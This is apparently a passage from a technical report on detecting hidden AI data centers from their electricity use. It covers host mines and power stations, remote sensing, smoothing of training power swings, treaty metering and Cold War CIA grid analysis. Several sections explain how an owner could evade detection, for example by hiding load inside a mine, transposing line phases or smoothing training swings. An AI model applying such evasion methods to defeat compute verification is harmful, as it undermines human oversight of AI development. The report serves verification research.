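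The mills' size provides a second check. The power a mill can use rises roughly in proportion to its length and to its diameter to the power of 2.5. Oyu Tolgoi's coarse mills are 11.6 m in diameter and 6.9 m long, and its fine mills are 7.3 m in diameter and 11 m long. Scaling from 20 MW for each coarse mill gives 10 MW for each fine mill, 12% below the true rating. Mills are usually indoors, so the analyst needs construction photographs, a visit or the manufacturer's records to learn their dimensions.

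The size of a plant's mills limits the power it can use for grinding, but does not determine how much ore it processes. Oyu Tolgoi's concentrator once averaged 139,000 tonnes a day over five days, 46% above its design rate. At that rate, the mills could have used no more than 14.8 kWh per tonne. Softer ore can therefore reduce the energy used per tonne by nearly a third at the same plant.

Suppose a mine processes 30,000 tonnes a day at 35 kWh per tonne, which makes its load 44 MW. The analyst knows this figure to within 25%, or 11 MW. A separate estimate puts the total power reaching the site at 164 MW, to within 15%, or 25 MW. Both percentages are assumptions, and each represents one standard deviation, so the true value has about a two-thirds chance of falling inside the range. If the errors are independent, they combine as

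√(11² + 25²) ≈ 27 MW.

The hidden load is then 120 ± 27 MW. Even at the low end of that range, the mine cannot account for all the power.

If the mine uses 150 MW and the total is 170 MW, the errors are 37.5 MW and 25.5 MW, which combine to 45 MW. The hidden load is then 20 ± 45 MW, so the site could have a small hall or none. The table adds two cases with the same percentage errors.

| Host load | Total power | Estimated hidden load |
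|---|---|---|
| 44 MW | 164 MW | 120 ± 27 MW |
| 150 MW | 270 MW | 120 ± 55 MW |
| 250 MW | 370 MW | 120 ± 84 MW |
| 150 MW | 170 MW | 20 ± 45 MW |

A mine or power station can hide a data center's load when the host's own load is large by comparison. With these errors, the estimated hidden load is less than twice its uncertainty once the host load is more than about 1.4 times the hidden load. By this standard, an owner needs a host load of about 170 MW or more to hide a 120 MW hall.

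Better electrical measurements help less when the host is larger. If the analyst knew the total to within 2%, the first result would improve from 120 ± 27 MW to 120 ± 11 MW. The result for the 150 MW mine with a total of 170 MW would improve only from 20 ± 45 MW to 20 ± 38 MW, because most of the uncertainty comes from the mine.

Treating the two estimates as independent is reasonable if one comes from tailings and mills and the other from electrical evidence, but not if the owner supplies both figures, since a dishonest owner would make them agree. Sometimes a foreign company has an independent record of the electricity it supplies to a mine. Oyu Tolgoi buys its electricity from Inner Mongolia, in China, and Kamoa-Kakula imports some of its electricity from Zambia and Mozambique. However, a supplier's records don't include electricity the mine generates itself, and Kamoa-Kakula has its own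 generators.

The 25% error for the mine is optimistic unless the analyst knows the site well. At the Chilean average of 35 kWh per tonne, the first two phases of Kamoa-Kakula should need 37 MW. Subtracting that from the actual 105 MW, with the same percentage errors, leaves an apparent hidden load of 68 ± 18 MW. An analyst who trusted the average would be almost certain that there was a secret facility, but it is more likely that this mine uses far more electricity per tonne.

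Extra processing can cause the same mistake. Kamoa-Kakula's owners were also building a smelter, which a calculation based only on mining and milling would leave out. At Resolution, the options for handling and storing tailings would need from 5 to 34 MW. The analyst therefore has to list every plant on the site before subtracting.

A sudden increase in power is not a reliable sign of a hidden data center, because a mine's own demand can also grow. African Review's *Kamoa-Kakula secures hydropower supply* reports that the mining complex's demand is projected to rise from 208 MW in December 2025 to 347 MW in December 2028. That increase of 139 MW is larger than the load of the hall in the example.

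### Cryptocurrency mines and ordinary data centers

A cryptocurrency mine's load already looks like computing, so a consumption record that would look odd for an ore mine would look normal there. Its machines usually run day and night, though some operators switch them off when electricity is expensive.

The subtraction still works in principle. Bitcoin mines make guesses at a numerical puzzle, and the power they draw equals the number of guesses per second times the energy each guess takes. A site that makes 10 million trillion guesses a second draws 200 MW if its machines use 20 joules per trillion guesses, and 300 MW if it has older machines that use 30 joules. An analyst who knew the site's guess rate but not the age of its machines could be wrong by 100 MW, almost as much as the hall draws.

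Heat is a better check, because cryptocurrency mines normally keep their machines in large sheds on the surface, where their waste heat shows up in thermal images. *SatVu maps crypto miners' heat from space in Texas* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes a thermal satellite image, with pixels 3.5 m across, of a large bitcoin mine in Rockdale. SatVu, the company that took the image, says it shows heat from rooftop chillers, transformers and electrical yards, and which parts of the site are running.

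If half the sheds at such a site were cold while its transformers ran near full load, some of the power would have to be going elsewhere. A rough comparison is enough for that inference, but measuring the heat in megawatts would be much harder because wind, roof materials and the type of cooling all affect the temperatures a satellite records. Lagonsin reports SatVu's own account of its product, with no test against metered power.

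Surface sheds also don't explain a tunnel or a heap of fresh rock. An owner could declare an underground cryptocurrency mine, which would explain the portal, the power and the cooling. Inspectors would then have to go inside, where they could quickly tell the difference because specialized bitcoin machines contain chips that do only one kind of calculation and cannot train AI models.

An ordinary data center could be an even better place to hide AI chips than a mine or a power station. Scher and Thiergart cite estimates that about 500 data centers worldwide have more than 10 MW of capacity and that AI accounted for less than 20% of data center power in 2024. A government could put AI chips in one of these buildings without adding a line, a transformer or a cooling unit. Partly for this reason, they argue that inspectors should track chips from the factory onward and treat the search for secret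 data centers as a supplement.

### Hydropower and pumped storage

A hall built beside an underground hydropower station could use the station's access tunnels, transformers and high-voltage line. The owner could also excavate the hall and the station at the same time and send the rock from both to the same dump.

The hall may not need a new line. A large generator typically produces power at 10–20 kV, and the station's main transformers raise the voltage for export. The hall can draw its power before the transformers, through cables inside the mountain. The export line then carries 120 MW less but looks the same. When the turbines stop, power can flow back in through the same line and transformers.

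One turbine could be enough. African Review reports that a single refurbished unit at Inga II, the Congolese dam that supplies Kamoa-Kakula, has a capacity of 178 MW. The power from falling water is

P = density × gravity × flow × height × efficiency.

A hydropower station with a drop of 300 m and an efficiency of 90% needs about 45 m³ of water per second to generate 120 MW. If the same water carried away all the hall's heat, it would warm by only 0.6°C. A hydropower station can therefore hide the cooling almost as well as the power supply.

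An analyst could estimate how much the station generates from its flow and height, then subtract what it exports. But the station usually generates much more power than the hall uses, so the errors are large compared with the hall's load. Suppose a station generates 1,000 MW, known to within 10%, and exports 880 MW, known to within 5%. The difference is 120 ± 109 MW, which is weak evidence of a hidden load.

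Pumped-storage stations routinely draw power from the grid to pump water uphill when electricity is cheap, then let it run back through the turbines when demand is high. At Dinorwig, the Welsh station with the buried line, a 120 MW hall would draw the equivalent of only 7% of the station's capacity.

The hall would be more obvious in the station's energy accounts. A 1,000 MW station that generates for six hours a day produces 6,000 megawatt-hours (MWh). If it returns 75% of the energy it stores, it needs 8,000 MWh for pumping. A 120 MW hall running all day would cut daily exports to 5,280 MWh and raise imports to 10,160 MWh. The station would then appear to return only 52% of the energy it took in, which any competent engineer would recognize as abnormal. But this calculation requires the meter readings, which a government that owned both the station and the grid could keep secret.

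### Gas and nuclear power on site

A hall with its own power plant needs no grid line, but the plant has other requirements. The table gives approximate figures for a steady 120 MW, assuming that gas turbines and diesel engines turn 40% of their fuel's energy into electricity and a reactor turns a third of its heat into electricity. The last column includes heat from the hall.

| Supply | What the site needs | Heat released |
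|---|---|---|
| Grid line | A 220 kV connection | 120 MW |
| Hydropower | 45 m³ of water per second, with a 300 m drop | 120 MW |
| Gas turbines | 720,000 m³ of gas a day, air and an exhaust | 300 MW |
| Diesel engines | 24 tanker trucks a day, air and an exhaust | 300 MW |
| Nuclear reactor | About 3 tonnes of uranium fuel a year, and cooling water | 360 MW |

A gas supply may be easier to hide than an electrical one. A high-pressure pipe about 25 cm wide could deliver the gas over 20 km. It would fit in one narrow trench, without the concrete joint bays that a high-voltage cable needs. In a region with many gas pipelines, another one would attract little attention.

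The exhaust is a stronger clue. Turbines producing 120 MW take in roughly 350 kg of air per second and release it at around 500°C. On the surface, the turbines are easy to see, as they were at Colossus. Inside a mountain, they would need large air passages and at least one hot outlet, which a thermal satellite might find. The owner could make the outlet fainter by cooling the exhaust with water or mixing it with fresh air, but the same amount of heat would still have to leave.

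Diesel is practical only as a backup or for a short training run. A hall that relied on it would need a tanker truck every hour, day and night. A busy mine could explain some of that traffic, since its vehicles and generators also burn diesel.

Developers have ordinary commercial reasons to want a data center without a grid connection. *Renaissance unveils subterranean data centre design* (Salivio, 2026) reports that a company is offering a design for an underground site that would hold up to 1,000 MW of computing equipment and use no grid electricity. The design's figures are targets that nobody has tested in the field, and Salivio does not identify the power source, so the design is not evidence that anyone can run such a site unnoticed.

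A nuclear reactor leaves the fewest signs of fuel use because it needs no pipeline or exhaust, and a truck could bring a year's fuel in a few trips. France ran a reactor of about 300 MW in an underground cavern at Chooz, near the Belgian border, from 1967 to 1991. Scher and Thiergart count at least 100 American naval reactors and judge that a state could secretly set up hundreds of megawatts of supply, though not easily.

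That judgment applies to what a few governments might manage, because only a handful of countries build naval reactors. On most nuclear ships, much of the power turns the propellers, so a builder would have to add generators. The project would also need specialists, security and a supply of reactor fuel, all of which intelligence agencies already watch.

Cooling is the main physical clue to a reactor. The reactor and the hall would together release about 360 MW of heat, three times as much as the hall alone. Removing that heat with water that warms by 10°C would take 8.6 m³ per second, the flow of a small river. The heat would barely warm a large river or the sea, but it would noticeably warm a mountain stream.

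### What the absence of a line proves

If an analyst finds no high-voltage line near a mountain, the mountain probably does not contain a hall with its own overhead grid connection. A hall there could still get power from a buried cable, a generator, or a host such as a mine or power station.

Failing to find an overhead line may be only weak evidence against a hall. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 10% chance that a mountain contains a large hall, and that half of all such halls would have an overhead line that a search would always find. If the search finds no line, the chance falls only to about 5%.

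The absence of visible power lines and substations is stronger evidence against an underground data center when the site is remote, has no mine, power station or gas pipeline nearby, and shows no trench in years of satellite images. The main remaining ways to power a data center there are a buried cable that the images missed or a reactor, which most governments could not install.

Near a large host, the lack of a separate line is almost no evidence against a hidden data center. But hosts large enough to hide a 120 MW hall are uncommon. Parshall counted only about fifty American industrial sites with an average load of at least 150 MW. A country's largest mines, factories and power stations would be few enough for inspectors to check one by one.

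## Measuring the power that flows

The line and transformers in the example would look the same whether the hall drew 120 MW, 200 MW or almost nothing. If the hall shares a mine's supply, the analyst also needs to know the total power reaching the site before subtracting the mine's share. In both cases, the analyst has to measure the electricity itself. A grid keeps its voltage within a few percent of the rated value, so power is nearly proportional to current, and most remote methods detect current or one of its effects.

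Accuracy falls quickly with distance. A meter wired into the circuit can be accurate to within 1%, while a satellite can do little more than show that a transformer is switched on.

### Magnetic sensing from the air

*Characterization of Underground Facilities* (Happer, Cornwall and colleagues, 1999) surveys ways to find out what happens inside underground sites. JASON, a group of independent scientists who advise the US government, produced the study for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. The group heard a briefing on airborne magnetic sensors that were said to detect power lines up to 40 km away and 100 m below ground, with a resolution of 5 m on the surface when flown at 100 m. The study suggests using these sensors to trace a site's power supply back to its substations. The 40 km range is an unusually ambitious claim, and the study gives no test results for it.

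The sensors worked by detecting unbalanced current, which matters a great deal for what they could measure. A single long wire carrying a current I produces a magnetic field, at a distance r, of

B (microtesla) = 0.2 × I (A) / r (m).

In a balanced three-phase circuit, the three currents add up to zero at every instant. From far away their fields nearly cancel, and what remains is due to the gaps between the conductors. For three conductors in a row, each a distance s from the next, the field is roughly

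B = 0.2 × √3 × I × s / r².

Doubling the distance cuts the magnetic field of a balanced circuit to a quarter. In practice the three currents are never exactly equal, and the small difference returns through the ground or the wires at the top of the towers. This unbalanced current acts more like the current in a single wire, so its field only halves when the distance doubles.

The table applies both formulas to the example, assuming a total of 330 A, a spacing of 6 m and an imbalance of 1%. Fields are in nanotesla (nT), or thousandths of a microtesla.

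| Distance | Field of the balanced current | Field of the unbalanced current |
|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 69 nT | 6.6 nT |
| 1 km | 0.69 nT | 0.66 nT |
| 10 km | 0.007 nT | 0.07 nT |
| 40 km | 0.0004 nT | 0.02 nT |

Beyond about 1 km, the unbalanced current produces most of the field. A distant sensor can therefore show that a line is live but cannot measure its load, because the imbalance might be 0.3% or 3% at the same load.

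The sensor in the briefing had a noise level of 0.00005 nT for a one-second measurement, so in theory it could detect even the weakest field in the table. But the figures for 10 and 40 km are too high because they ignore currents that the line's field induces in the soil, which cancel much of the field at long range. By the study's formula, such fields penetrate about 700 m into ordinary soil at 50 Hz.

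Other power lines are a worse problem because every line on a grid runs at the same frequency. Suppose a large line 5 km from the sensor carries 1,000 A with the same 1% imbalance. Its field at the sensor is 0.4 nT, six times the field from the hall's line 10 km away.

An owner can also weaken the field at almost no cost by having the two circuits on a tower carry their phases in opposite order from top to bottom. Their fields then largely cancel, and the remainder falls with the cube of distance. At 100 m it would be less than a tenth as strong as in the table. Utilities already do this to reduce the fields near homes, so the arrangement would not look suspicious.

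Two other military research reports from the period show how hard magnetic sensing is, though neither tested the sensor in the briefing. Ganguly (1999), in *Experimental Demonstration of Underground Structure Characterization Using Sensitive Magnetic Sensors*, warns that the sensor's stability is critical even on a low-flying drone. The Earth's field is about 50,000 nT, so a sensor that shakes by a thousandth of a degree can record a false signal of nearly 1 nT. Combining readings along three axes into a single total removes much of this error but discards information about direction.

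*Detection and Imaging of Underground Structures by Exploiting ELF/VLF Radiowaves* (Stolarczyk, 2000) describes a different approach, which sends low-frequency radio waves into the ground. The waves induce currents in buried cables, pipes and rails, which then emit weaker waves. Surveys on foot at four sites, including a drug-smuggling tunnel near San Diego, showed that a receiver on the surface could trace a tunnel and estimate its depth. The method would help an inspector look for an undeclared cable near a portal, but it cannot measure load, because a live cable responds in much the same way as a dead cable or a water pipe.

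Machinery inside the mountain also produces a magnetic field, but the field of a compact source falls with the cube of distance. A stray current of 1,000 A around a loop of 10 m² would produce only 0.001 nT at 1 km. Happer and colleagues rate magnetic detection as uncertain, mainly because natural magnetic noise from lightning and the upper atmosphere may hide the signal.

### Sensors on or beside the line

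The same study finds small sensors on or near the line more promising. Its summary table lists a range of about 100 m for power-line sensing, far less than the 40 km in the briefing. A sensor could sit on a cable, insulator or tower, draw its power from the line's field, and send its readings by radio or by changing how it reflects a laser beam.

Such a sensor could record how current varies through the day, as well as distortions in the voltage and current, which reveal the type of equipment in use. For example, rectifiers, which convert alternating current to direct current, draw current with a characteristic waveform. Servers contain rectifiers, but so do aluminum smelters and variable-speed motors, and modern server power supplies correct most of the distortion.

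An analyst can measure current with a sensor clamped around a conductor without knowing the sensor's distance from the other wires. Industrial clamps are commonly accurate to about 1%. Position matters much more for a sensor on the ground, because the field falls roughly with the square of distance. Misjudging the distance to the wires by 5% changes the estimated current by about 10%. The wires also hang lower on hot days, which looks like a rise in load unless the analyst corrects for it.

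Placing a sensor secretly is the difficult part. Happer and colleagues suggest that a very small drone, released by a larger aircraft some distance away, could fit a clamp around a high conductor. They acknowledge that the owner might later find the drone. They describe sending data with a small radar reflector that switches on and off as a radar passes overhead. It would send tens to hundreds of bits per second, enough for several current readings each second.

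They also considered two ways to sense a line from long range, and say both would need considerable work to show they are feasible. One is to pick up the radio noise from corona, the faint electrical discharge around high-voltage wires. Corona depends on voltage and weather, so it would show that a line was energized but not how much power it carried. The other is to use radar to detect vibrations that unbalanced currents cause in cables and towers. These vibrations would be between 0.01 and 1 mm, and wind moves the wires far more.

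### Heat and vibration from transformers

A loaded transformer gives off more heat than an idle one, but the difference is limited because the core produces heat whenever the transformer is switched on. If core and coil losses in the three 80 MVA transformers are in the same proportion as in the auctioned 220 MVA unit, they give off only 1.9 times as much heat at the hall's normal load as they would with no load.

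An analyst who could measure that heat to within 20% would estimate the hall's draw at between 90 and 144 MW. The estimate gets much worse at lighter loads. If the hall drew 68 MW, the same measurement error would give a range of 19 to 95 MW.

Measuring the heat to within 20% would be difficult. A thermal image shows surface temperature, and a transformer with its fans off can be hotter than a more heavily loaded one with its fans on. Sun, wind and the paint's condition also affect the reading. In SatVu's thermal images of the bitcoin mine in Texas, each pixel was 3.5 m across, so a transformer the size of those in the example would cover about three pixels. Images like these can show which transformers are in service. A camera on the ground or a drone would give a better reading, but the analyst would still need to know the transformer's loss figures and whether its fans were running.

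The load on overhead wires is hard to measure with thermal imaging. With both circuits in service, each wire carries 165 A, which heats it about 3% as much as 900 A would. That might warm the wire by one or two degrees, less than sunlight does. The wire would also fill less than 1% of a 3.5 m pixel.

Transformers also hum. The hum from the core depends mainly on voltage, while the vibration of the coils grows with the square of the current. Happer and colleagues list transformers and power lines among the targets for laser vibrometry, which measures how fast a surface is moving from the change in frequency of a laser beam reflected off it. They expect such targets to move at around a millionth of a meter per second, which commercial instruments can detect. The field tests they describe were on an exhaust stack and the ground above a tunnel-boring machine, so it is unknown how accurately the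 method can measure transformer load. Thermal cameras and lasers both need a view of the transformer, which an owner can block with a roof.

Warm exhaust air is another clue because it makes the background shimmer. The JASON study calculates that an observer 3 km from a vent could easily see this with a lens 6 cm wide. The observer must be near the ground, with distant hills behind the vent, because the effect is very weak when viewed from above. Shimmer would indicate that a site was operating, but a hall that sends its heat into a river would produce little of it.

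### Grid frequency, voltage and utility records

When a large load switches on, generators slow slightly and the frequency of the whole grid falls. Anyone with a sensor plugged into an ordinary wall socket can record this. On a continental grid where a shortage of 20,000 MW would lower the frequency by 1 Hz (an assumed but realistic figure), a 120 MW hall would lower it by 0.006 Hz. Ordinary variations are several times as large. On an island grid where a shortage of 500 MW would lower the frequency by 1 Hz, the same hall would lower it by 0.24 Hz, which the operator would notice immediately.

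Frequency sensors detect changes, so they pick up almost nothing from a hall that ramps up slowly and then runs steadily. They also provide little information about location, because the frequency is nearly the same everywhere on a grid.

Voltage changes are more local. Suppose the hall connects at a point where a short circuit would draw 5,000 MVA. Switching on its 39 MVAr of reactive load would then lower the voltage there by about 0.8%. The drop shrinks toward stronger parts of the grid, and equipment at the substation may correct it within a minute. A sensor in a nearby town might therefore detect sudden changes in the hall's load but be unable to measure its steady draw.

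Utility records are far more accurate, since the meters used to bill large customers typically have errors of around 0.5% or less. They are also detailed enough to show how a load changes through the day. But the analyst has to obtain them, and a government that owns the grid can alter them.

A falsified record still has to agree with the rest of the grid. Power entering a region must equal the power its customers use plus the losses in the wires. If a region takes in 5,000 MW and normally loses 5%, leaving a 120 MW hall out of the records would raise the apparent losses to 7.4%. An outsider with reliable regional totals might notice. The government could hide the hall better by spreading the hall's consumption over thousands of fictitious customers.

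### The pattern of AI training

A steady load is weak evidence of computing, but large training runs can produce rapid power swings that few other loads produce. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025) describes these swings using measurements from a large training job on Nvidia H100 servers. The paper comes from Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia, which have direct access to the data and an interest in reducing the swings.

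The swings occur because thousands of chips work in step. Each chip processes its share of the training data at close to maximum power, then exchanges results with the others so that all of them can update the same model. Much of the chip sits idle during this exchange, and its power can fall close to the idle level. The cycle may take a second or less, or a few tens of seconds, depending on the job. Saving a copy of the model or recovering from a fault causes further drops.

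Most of the variation in the measured job was between 0.2 and 3 Hz, or from one cycle every five seconds to three cycles per second. Choukse and colleagues say the swings can reach tens or hundreds of megawatts at the largest sites.

The hall in the example could hold about 92,000 H100s, which at 0.7 kW each would use 64 MW. If every chip dropped to 0.1 kW at once, the hall's draw would fall by 55 MW, and the current on the line would fall from 330 A to about 180 A. Real swings would usually be smaller, because training software overlaps some communication with computation.

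A meter must take more than six readings per second to record a 3 Hz swing. Utilities commonly compare planned and actual consumption over intervals of 5 to 15 minutes, and averaging over such an interval erases the swing.

Grid operators have their own reasons to look for these swings, because power grids have natural frequencies at which a small, repeated push can build into a large oscillation. Long lines between regions tend to oscillate below 1 Hz, and neighboring generators between about 1 and 2.5 Hz. The shafts of large turbines can twist back and forth at 7 Hz and above, and prolonged twisting can crack them. In January 2019 a faulty power plant in Florida set off an oscillation that stopped only when operators took the plant out of service. The plant's output was swinging by about 200 MW, which a very large training job could also do.

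This suggests that a big enough training run could be noticeable far from the site. There is less evidence from actual AI data centers. Choukse and colleagues write that several utilities have documented effects from synchronized computing, but the document they cite is from 2019, before training runs of this size existed. Nvidia says, without giving measurements, that the sudden changes can cause voltage spikes or sags for other customers.

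### How operators smooth the swings

An owner can remove most of the pattern in a data center's power draw, and a commercial operator may have to do so before a utility will connect the site. Utilities may limit how fast the draw can rise or fall, how much it can vary from moment to moment, and how much of that variation can occur at sensitive frequencies.

The simplest method is to give the chips useless work during the pauses. Choukse and colleagues built software called Firefly that monitors each chip and starts extra calculations when its activity drops. It could hold a chip's power as high as its rated maximum, and it slowed the real work by less than 5%. But the extra calculations waste electricity, and a fault in them can crash the training job.

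Newer chips have a similar feature built in. On Nvidia's GB200, operators can set a minimum power level and limit how quickly power rises and falls. In a simulation using the measured training job, a minimum of 90% of rated power increased energy use by 10.5%. Power can still vary by at least 20% of the rated level, because the chips can briefly exceed their rating by 10%. If the chips in the example had this feature, their 64 MW could still vary by about 13 MW, enough for a fast meter at the site to detect.

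Sources disagree about how long the feature lasts. Oracle's *A Tiny GPU Heartbeat for Smoothing AI Power Spikes* puts its service life at one to two years, depending on use. Oracle chose the software method described in the paper partly because of this short life. Choukse and colleagues call the feature's expected life reasonable compared with the five years operators typically keep a chip, but say real use will give a more accurate estimate.

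Storage smooths the load without wasting much energy. Batteries or capacitors in each rack charge while the chips communicate and discharge while they compute. To smooth a 55 MW swing every five seconds in the example hall, the storage would have to absorb or release 27.5 MW for 2.5 seconds at a time. That is 19 kWh, far less than 1% of the energy in the batteries that protect the computers from power cuts. Endurance is harder to achieve, since the equipment would go through about six million cycles a year.

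Slow changes need much more storage. Spreading a sudden shutdown of the whole hall over ten minutes would take about 10 MWh. Choukse and colleagues therefore recommend using storage to handle the rapid swings and controlling the chips themselves to handle starting and stopping.

Rapid swings are thus good evidence of synchronized computing, but their absence does little to rule out an AI data center. A site with good smoothing looks like any other steady load, and a site that runs many small jobs instead of a single large one may look the same. Smoothing equipment is ordinary commercial technology, so buying it would not suggest an attempt to hide anything.

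### Telling a hall from a mine or furnace

Most of a mine's load varies much more slowly than that of AI training. For example, a hoist that lifts 40 tonnes at 15 m per second needs about 6 MW at full speed and takes 100 seconds to raise the load 1,500 m. Its power draw then drops while it slows down, unloads and prepares for the next trip. The cycle lasts about two minutes, more than twenty times as long as the slowest swings in the measured training job. Several hoists working out of step would partly even out their combined load.

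Grinding mills run almost continuously. Their power draw drifts with the hardness of the ore and falls suddenly when a mill stops. Stopping one of the coarse mills at Oyu Tolgoi would cut demand by up to 20 MW. A mill that size turns about nine times a minute, so any unevenness inside the drum could cause a small ripple at 0.16 Hz. That frequency is close to that of the slowest training swings, but the ripple would be far smaller than a 55 MW drop.

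Electric arc furnaces are easier to confuse with AI training. They melt scrap steel with an arc that jumps as the metal shifts, so their load can change by tens of megawatts within a second. But these changes are irregular, while training repeats the same cycle for hours, so an analyst with a few minutes of high-speed measurements could probably tell the two apart.

When a 250 MW mine shares its supply with a 120 MW hall, uncertainty about the mine's consumption can make it impossible to detect the hall by subtraction. The difference in timing could still reveal it. The mine adds very little variation at 0.2 to 3 Hz, so strong, regular swings in that range would stand out however large the mine was. They would show that the site contained synchronized computers, but would set only a minimum for how much power those computers used. A careful owner would smooth out the swings in the hall's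 load before they reached the shared substation.

### Monitoring power under an AI agreement

Three papers on verifying AI agreements include some form of power monitoring, and they assume different amounts of access. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists it among the methods that a country can use without the other side's permission. The country could obtain grid data through espionage or measure activity on the grid with devices. As a precedent, the paper cites economists who compared China's electricity consumption with its reported economic growth and suggested that the growth figures were exaggerated.

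Their proposal is brief and does not specify a device, range or margin of error. They accept that such coarse measurements might catch only large violations, and they list ways to evade them, including placing a data center inside a power plant. Of the available methods, espionage looks more promising than remote devices, because a stolen meter record is much more accurate than a distant magnetic or thermal reading.

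Scher and Thiergart propose watching off-grid generation as well as the grid. For known data centers, they also propose "power accounting", which compares the power a site draws with the power its declared chips should draw. A large excess would suggest that the owner had more chips than it declared. They warn that this comparison is difficult where a site mixes old and new chips, or AI chips and other computers.

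Cooling adds further uncertainty. Under Epoch AI's assumptions, a site with 80 MW of computing equipment could draw from 96 to 112 MW at peak. An efficient operator could use the 16 MW difference to run about 12,000 undeclared H100s.

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) rely on meters inside declared data centers. They say a few standard electricity meters may be enough to measure a whole site, while precise readings from individual chips could require new parts in thousands of servers. They want to check whether the declared work accounts for all the computing a site could have done, but power readings alone are too coarse for that. They write that these readings might help distinguish training from serving users, but could not show that a particular training run followed the rules.

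They discuss cheating by the owner more than the other two papers do. Meters would need seals or cases that show tampering, with cameras as a further check. Inspectors would look for hidden cables and unmetered generators, and compare the meter readings with the site's cooling, electrical equipment and heat. To protect secrets, inspectors could read the meters' records on site under the owner's supervision, as nuclear inspectors do. The owner could also open a random sample of the meters to make sure they did nothing besides metering.

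### Remote sensing compared with meters and inspection

The table summarizes what each method could reveal about the 120 MW hall. The errors are estimates because there are few public tests of these methods on data centers.

| Method | Distance | What it can show | Likely error in the hall's draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed meter | In the circuit | Power, and the load pattern if the meter is fast | About 0.5%, or 0.6 MW |
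| Clamp on each conductor | Touching the line | Current and its pattern | A few percent |
| Magnetic sensor on the ground | Tens of meters | Current and its pattern | 10–20% |
| Airborne magnetic sensor | 100 m to a few km | Route of a live line | 20% or more when close; no useful estimate beyond 1 km |
| Thermal imaging | Ground to orbit | Which transformers are on | 25% at best, often far more |
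| Frequency or voltage sensor | Same town or grid | Sudden changes in load | No useful estimate |

Meters need the owner's consent, but they can be some distance from anything secret. The 20 km line in the example would lose only about 0.2 MW as heat, so a meter at the grid end would read almost the same as one at the portal. Inspectors could therefore measure how much grid power the hall draws without going near the mountain. The owner might still object to a fast meter, because it would show when training runs started, stopped or failed. Daily totals would reveal less, but they would also hide the pattern that identifies training.

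To find undeclared sites, inspectors could check an entire grid substation. The currents flowing into a set of busbars must equal the currents flowing out. If ten circuits meet there, each carrying 1,000 A, and each meter has an independent error of 0.5%, the combined error is about 16 A, or 6 MVA at 220 kV. A secret circuit to the hall would leave a gap of 330 A, even if its cable was underground and the trench was no longer visible. To find a secret branch partway along a declared line, inspectors could compare the power entering one end with the power leaving the other.

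Metering works only at substations that inspectors can enter, and a large country has thousands of substations. Inspectors would still need satellite images and other intelligence to decide where to look. They would also need to check every circuit to make sure that none bypassed the meters.

Inspectors at the hall's own substation could read each transformer's rating at every stage of cooling from its plate, instead of estimating it from the size of the tank in images. Many transformers also have temperature gauges with a second pointer that stays at the highest reading since someone last reset it. A high reading on a supposedly idle transformer would need explaining, although the owner could reset the pointer before the visit.

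A meter on the grid connection can't measure power that the owner generates on site. A hall with its own reactor or gas turbines could draw nothing from the grid and pass every check at the substation. Inspectors would need access to the tunnels to rule that out.

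## How analysts estimated power at secret nuclear plants

In the late 1950s the CIA had to estimate how much electricity secret Soviet nuclear plants were using, with no meters, sensors or inspectors near them. *The Decryption of a Picture* (Lowenhaupt, 1967) gives an insider's account of the work on three sites in the Ural Mountains. The case is useful because the CIA later got aerial photographs good enough to check one of the estimates.

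Electricity mattered because a gaseous diffusion plant's output is proportional to the electricity it uses. Natural uranium contains less than 1% uranium-235 (U-235), the isotope that bombs need. The plant raises that share by pumping uranium gas day and night through thousands of porous barriers, which molecules containing U-235 pass through slightly faster.

### A censored photograph of the grid

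The three sites were a diffusion plant at Verkh-Neyvinsk, a plutonium complex at Kyshtym and an unidentified complex near Nizhnyaya Tura. The Soviet government treated electricity in the Urals as a secret, censored articles about it and restricted travel. The CIA had only two serious accounts of the whole grid, both 1944 reports written for the German general staff.

In August 1958 Charles Reeves, a CIA engineer who had once controlled power flows around Boston, found a photograph in the Soviet magazine *Ogonyok*. It showed the control room for the Urals grid, in Sverdlovsk (now Yekaterinburg), where a diagram of power stations, lines and substations covered one wall. Censors had taped over the names and meters, and the magazine had cropped the edges.

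Reeves had never seen a Soviet control room. At first he could not tell how large an area the diagram covered, which voltages it included, which way was north or what the dots meant. He first identified the Kama hydroelectric station near Perm. He knew from a Soviet trade journal how its lines connected, and he recognized the pattern in the lower left corner of the picture. Published reports described two 220 kV lines from Kama to a substation serving Sverdlovsk, so he could follow those lines across the diagram and identify what they connected to.

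Reeves used visitors' reports to test his reading of the symbols. British engineers had toured two Urals power stations in 1957 and seen five generators at one and eight at the other. The panels he had matched to those stations showed the same numbers of dots. The number of generators at a third station, still under construction, showed that the photograph was taken between mid-1957 and July 1958.

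The reconstruction took about five months. By his own count, Reeves used 103 references from Soviet newspapers and technical journals, 4 reports from visiting delegations, 11 from returned prisoners of war and about 25 local photographs. He also had aerial photographs from American camera balloons that had drifted across the Soviet Union. In one, the width of a clearing through forest suggested two 110 kV lines side by side. A second copy of the magazine picture, cropped slightly higher, pointed to a 220 kV substation at Verkh-Neyvinsk.

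Some of the best evidence came from a Soviet book celebrating 40 years of electric power in the Urals. It gave the length of the first 220 kV line from Nizhnyaya Tura "to Sverdlovsk" as 102 miles (164 km). Reeves measured that distance along the railroad and found that it ended at Verkh-Neyvinsk, short of Sverdlovsk. Another balloon photograph showed that the route bypassed the industrial city of Nizhniy Tagil. Reeves concluded that the large power station at Nizhnyaya Tura existed to supply the two nuclear sites at either end of the line.

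### Why Reeves worked from lines and power stations

Reeves could have estimated the power passing through each substation within narrow limits if he had been able to count its transformers. The panels for substations had dots on them that could have been either transformers or switches. He judged that the dots nearest the lines were switches, from which he could learn very little because a switch can carry any load up to its rating. He therefore calculated the flows from the lines and power stations instead.

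In the calculation, the power entering each junction must equal the power leaving it. Where power can take more than one route between the same two points, it divides according to how easily each route carries it, so a line twice as long as an otherwise identical one carries half as much. An engineer who knows the output of the power stations, the layout of the lines and the approximate needs of the ordinary customers can work out how much power is left for an unknown customer. Economists elsewhere in the CIA also used subtraction, but they applied it to energy over months or years. Reeves worked with power at a given moment, which suited plants that ran at a constant level.

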